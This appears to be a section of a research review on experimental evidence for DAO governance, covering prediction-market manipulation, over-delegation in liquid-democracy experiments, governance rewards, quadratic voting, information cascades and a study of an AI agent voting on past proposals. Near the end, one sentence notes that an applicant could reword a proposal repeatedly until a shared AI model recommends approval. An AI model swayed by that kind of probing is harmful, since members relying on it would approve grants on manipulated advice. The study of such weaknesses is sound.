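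A trial at the data-storage network Filecoin came closer to holographic consensus, because people bet on a funding decision instead of its effects. *Resolving the Filecoin RetroPGF Round 2 Prediction Markets* describes two markets, one on which projects would finish in the top tenth of a funding round and one on which would finish in the bottom tenth. People traded notably more in the top-tenth market. Bettors on DAOstack also mostly backed proposals, though its downstake gave them a reason to.

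### Trying to distort a price

Nobody knows whether manipulation caused the price spikes in MetaDAO's markets, but in a laboratory, researchers can decide who has a reason to distort the price. In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006), Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter had participants trade an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half knew one amount it wouldn't pay and the rest knew another, so together they had enough information to identify its value. In some sessions, certain traders also earned more if the median price was higher.

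Rational manipulators should bid too much, and rational opponents should profit by selling to them. As predicted, manipulators raised their bids and the other participants adjusted the prices at which they would trade. The market remained about as accurate as before.

Oprea and Porter (2008), in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, added observers who saw only the prices and used them to forecast the asset's value. Some traders had a stake in what the observers believed and tried to mislead them. The study found no evidence that this made the observers' forecasts less accurate. But *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* found that manipulators who had plenty of money and cared only about influencing the forecast could make prices uninformative and mislead the people who relied on them.

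Suspicion of manipulation can also do harm, even when nobody is manipulating the market. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) had participants act as managers who could base a decision on market prices. The managers made too little use of the information in the prices when manipulators were present, and suspicion alone was enough to make them choose worse policies. A DAO that automatically follows prices avoids this mistake, but it will also follow a price that someone has distorted.

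Laboratory studies usually include only a handful of markets, so they can easily miss a moderate effect. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) used 817 markets on Manifold, a forecasting website with about 10,000 active users at the time. Its users competed for status and for winnings they could donate to charity. In each market, the researchers chose at random whether to place a bet that raised the price by 5 percentage points, place one that lowered it by 5, or do nothing. They then collected prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

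If prices reflected only information about the event, other traders should have completely reversed the price changes caused by these random bets. They reversed part of each change, fairly quickly in the first week and more slowly afterwards, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. A second experiment, in markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars, had broadly similar results.

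The lasting effect doesn't prove that the traders were irrational. They couldn't know that the bets were random, and an unexplained purchase may mean that the buyer has new information. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, traders who maximise their expected utility can let a manipulation persist because they learn from the price. Traders in the 2006 experiment had an easier task, since they could expect the manipulators to push the price upwards.

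Rasooly and Rozzi found that prices were harder to shift in markets with more traders and in markets where another website estimated the odds of the same event. A market about a single DAO's proposal is likely to have few traders and no outside estimate.

Manifold's pricing formula also shows how cheap it can be to move a price slightly. The website keeps a reserve of "yes" and "no" shares for each market, and sets prices so that the product of the two quantities stays constant when someone trades. Suppose the reserve holds 100 of each, and a correct share pays $1. The price of "yes" is then 50 cents. Someone who spends $10.55 on "yes" raises its price to 55 cents and receives about 20 shares. If the true chance is 50 per cent, those shares are worth $10.05 on average, so the trader loses an average of 50 cents. With 10,000 shares of each kind in the reserve, the same price change would cost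 about $50.

In Optimism's contest, the forecasts for fifth and sixth place differed by less than a tenth of 1 per cent. A manipulator could have swapped them with a change much smaller than 5 points, which had to last only until the organisers awarded the grants.

### People who delegate too much

Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, tested whether people know when to let someone else vote for them. Their 300 participants, mostly students, joined by video call and earned about $25 each for 90 minutes. In groups of five or 15, they guessed which of two boxes contained a prize, after the computer sent each person a hint. Experts, who made up a fifth of each group, got hints that were right 70 per cent of the time. Everyone else's hints were right between 50 and 70 per cent of the time. Participants knew only how reliable their own hints were.

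Non-experts could give their vote to a randomly chosen expert in some rounds and could abstain in others. Everyone in a group wanted the same answer, and voting was free.

If Ana's hint is 60 per cent reliable, she should defer to an expert when only the two of them are involved. In a group, her vote also adds independent information. A group of five is right 71.7 per cent of the time if everyone votes, but only 70 per cent if the four non-experts all delegate to the expert. The best results require a little delegation or somewhat more abstention:

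| What non-experts do | Correct, groups of 5 | Correct, groups of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| All vote | 71.7% | 83.2% |
| Delegate only with very weak hints | 73.1% | 84.3% |
| Abstain only with weak hints | 72.4% | 84.9% |
| All abstain | 70.0% | 78.4% |

In theory, non-experts should delegate about 22 per cent of the time in small groups and 16 per cent in large ones. They delegated between two and three and a half times as often as that. The result was the same in the last ten rounds, so practice didn't correct it. By contrast, they abstained at close to the recommended rate of 40 per cent.

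In three of four comparisons, groups that could delegate made slightly worse decisions than groups in which everyone voted. The differences were too small to be statistically significant, because the two rules usually led to the same answer. Mooers and colleagues therefore resampled the participants' choices to simulate each experiment 100,000 times, and looked only at the decisions on which the rules gave different answers. Universal voting was right more often than delegation in about two thirds of the simulated experiments. Abstention did better than universal voting in more than half.

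This is some of the clearest evidence that people fail to optimise. Neither outside payoffs nor voting costs can explain the excessive delegation, because everyone gained from the same answer and there were no voting costs. It is also explained little by a second equilibrium, in which all non-experts delegate because no one person can then change the result. That equilibrium exists only in small groups, where just seven of the 90 participants who could have followed it always delegated. However, participants had little reason to work out the right rate, since even the best use of delegation would have raised the chance of a correct answer by less than 2 percentage points.

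In small groups, participants with hints that were at least 65 per cent reliable delegated 37 per cent of the time but abstained only 9 per cent. Mooers and colleagues suspect that, when deciding whether to delegate, people compare themselves with the expert and forget about everyone else. Abstaining may prompt them to ask who will vote instead.

A second experiment removed the exact percentages. The researchers showed 550 people recruited online a cloud of 300 moving dots for one second, and asked whether a small fraction of them were moving left or right. The experts were those who had recently scored in the top fifth. People again delegated more often than they abstained, 60 per cent more often in groups of 15 and more than twice as often in groups of five. They also overrated the experts. In the easier version, they thought experts were right 71 per cent of the time, but the true figure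 was 63 per cent. Voting by everyone again did better than delegation, including in groups of 125.

Mooers and colleagues also describe an experiment with more encouraging results, in which Berinsky and co-authors let people who knew one another choose their own delegates for general-knowledge questions. Votes tended to move to more competent people without becoming too concentrated, although groups with delegation didn't answer significantly more questions correctly.

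In related theoretical work, Strnad argues that partial abstention, in which a large token holder uses only some of her votes, is often a better way to weight informed voters than delegation. It lets her contribute what she knows without overwhelming everyone else's votes. His model assumes that she knows how reliable her own judgment is, but participants in these experiments often misjudged how much weight to give the experts.

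### Rewards, vote budgets and copying

Paying people to take part in governance increases participation. Optimism has given tokens worth about $28 million to more than 300,000 active participants. *The Effects of Retroactive Rewards on Participating in Online Governance*, by Hall and his co-authors, examines about a million accounts around one of these distributions. The announcement of the distribution led many more holders to delegate their tokens, especially those who had never done so, apparently in the hope of future rewards. Accounts that received a reward were also more likely to delegate afterwards, and this effect was stronger among small holders.

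People responded to the money as a rational-agent model predicts. But choosing a delegate takes only a few clicks, and the reward didn't depend on choosing a good one. Hall's team describes the increase as lasting "at least temporarily", so it may fade if holders stop expecting to be paid. Optimism didn't choose the recipients at random, so the researchers had to adjust for differences between accounts, which makes the reward's estimated effect less certain than it would be in a randomised experiment.

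Tests of quadratic voting have mostly replaced money with a fixed budget of votes or credits. Alessandra Casella and Luis Sanchez tested it with two samples of California residents, using four initiatives from 2016. They found that it let strongly motivated minorities win some votes and increased the estimated total benefit compared with majority voting. In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting to prioritize more than 100 bills that needed funding. Each legislator had 100 tokens, and giving one bill nine votes used 81 of them.

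A budget like this makes people weigh issues against one another, but not against money. A legislator gains nothing by saving tokens, whereas a DAO member who pays for votes could keep the cash. These uses therefore don't show whether members would buy the number of votes that Lalley and Weyl's theorem requires. They also avoided the problem of people voting from multiple accounts, because the organisers knew who was voting.

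Visible votes create another problem, which Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt studied in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). Students guessed which of two urns the experimenters were using. Urn A held two light balls and one dark, and urn B held one light and two dark. Each student privately saw one ball, then announced a guess and was paid if it was right. If the first two students say A, a third who sees a dark ball should still say A, because the combined evidence favours it by two to one. Everyone after her should also say A, whatever ball they see.

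Such cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which they could have. Copying was usually rational, but one time in nine the first two students both see a misleading ball, and the group then settles on the wrong urn no matter how many people follow. DAOs that publish running vote totals give members the same reason to copy. Hiding the totals until voting closes would remove that reason, though members could still follow someone who announces her vote on a forum.

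### Software as a voter

An AI system that reads proposals cheaply could reduce the effort of staying informed, the main reason for rational ignorance. In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) tested an AI agent on 3,383 past proposals from eight large DAOs, including Uniswap, Aave and Arbitrum. The agent received each proposal along with forum comments, similar past decisions, market data and the progress of the vote, and had to choose the option that would most help the organisation's long-term growth.

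The agent agreed with the final result 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 76.6 per cent for the average human voter. The size of that gap depends on the averaging method, because the first figure gives each proposal equal weight and the second gives each voter equal weight. The study's figures for different kinds of proposal imply that people agreed with the result about 88 per cent of the time if each proposal is weighted equally. On average, the agent's choice on a proposal matched 91 per cent of the votes, whether counted by person or by token.

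Most of these proposals were one-sided, with an average of 94 per cent of the voting power on the winning side. DXdao approved 93 per cent of its proposals while it was on xDai, so a program that always answered "yes" would have matched its results about as well as the agent did. Capponi and colleagues found 156 proposals on which the winner had at most 60 per cent support. The agent agreed with the result on 54 per cent of these, and on 58 per cent of those with a yes-or-no choice, which is not clearly better than tossing a coin.

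Seeing the votes hardly helped the agent, which matched 91.7 per cent of results without running totals or current discussion. This rules out copying as the main explanation, but the agent may have agreed with voters because routine proposals are easy to recognise.

Agreement with past votes would be a good measure of an agent's judgment only if those votes were good decisions. If large token holders passed a wasteful grant, an agent that supported it would be counted as correct. Capponi and colleagues also checked token prices in the days around each vote. For most kinds of proposal, prices rose 46 to 52 per cent of the time after the option the agent preferred, and 46 to 48 per cent after the one the DAO chose. The agent and the DAO usually picked the same option, so the figures could hardly have differed much. A better test would use decisions with a measurable outcome, such as whether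 a grant recipient delivered the promised work.

The agent used a small OpenAI model from 2024, so the study provides little evidence of what current models can do. The survey *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) found only isolated work on AI systems that take part in governance.

Researchers have gone further with forecasting. *Foresight Arena* (2026) scores AI forecasters against prediction-market prices, but the forecasters don't trade. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) replays 59 decisions by an AI trader on Polymarket, with a total of $580 at stake, to compare ways of turning forecasts into bets. A replay can't show how other traders would respond, which matters if the AI trader's bets help to decide a policy.

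DAO members who rely on AI models to vote could still make poor collective decisions, even if the models improve. If 101 members use the same model with the same instructions, their votes contain about as much independent information as a single vote. A grant applicant could also test different wordings of a proposal on that model until it recommends approval.

### Applying the results to DAOs

The mistakes in the delegation experiments are more likely to carry over to small token holders than to large ones. A small holder whose vote is worth 4 cents to her has less reason to think carefully than a student who is paid for correct answers. But students playing for $25 are poor substitutes for the investors who tried to take control of $24 million at Compound, because people with that much at stake can hire experts and plan for months.

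The experiments may also understate the harm delegation can do. Their experts were honest, correctly identified, and wanted what everyone else wanted. A DAO's delegates may be requesting grants themselves or selling their votes. The sessions were short and the groups kept changing, so participants had no time to build reputations, exchange favours or lobby one another in private, as DAOstack's users did.

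Laboratory participants delegated too often, while blockchain records show that holders in most DAOs never delegate at all. However, the experimenters asked each participant in every round whether to delegate, and most DAOs leave holders to find the option themselves. When ENS required anyone claiming its tokens to choose a delegate, participation was unusually high. The experiments may therefore predict what people do once they have to choose, but the records show that few holders reach that choice.

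The evidence on outside forecasters also differs between Optimism and DAOstack. Newcomers made up most of Optimism's forecasters, but outsiders placed at most 17 per cent of DAOstack's stakes. Optimism gave its newcomers free tokens, prizes and a public leaderboard, whereas DAOstack's outsiders had to buy GEN, pay fees and risk losing their stakes. This suggests that outsiders will forecast for a DAO if it costs them nothing, but it doesn't show that they will risk their own money or forecast well.

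None of these experiments tested holographic consensus itself. A DAO could test it by randomly setting the downstake at, say, $20 for some proposals and $200 for others. If outsiders placed many more bets for the larger reward, DAOstack's predictors probably stayed away because the rewards were too small. If outsiders ignored both rewards, even when a bet would have been clearly profitable, it's more likely that they didn't notice the reward, understand it or trust the DAO to pay.
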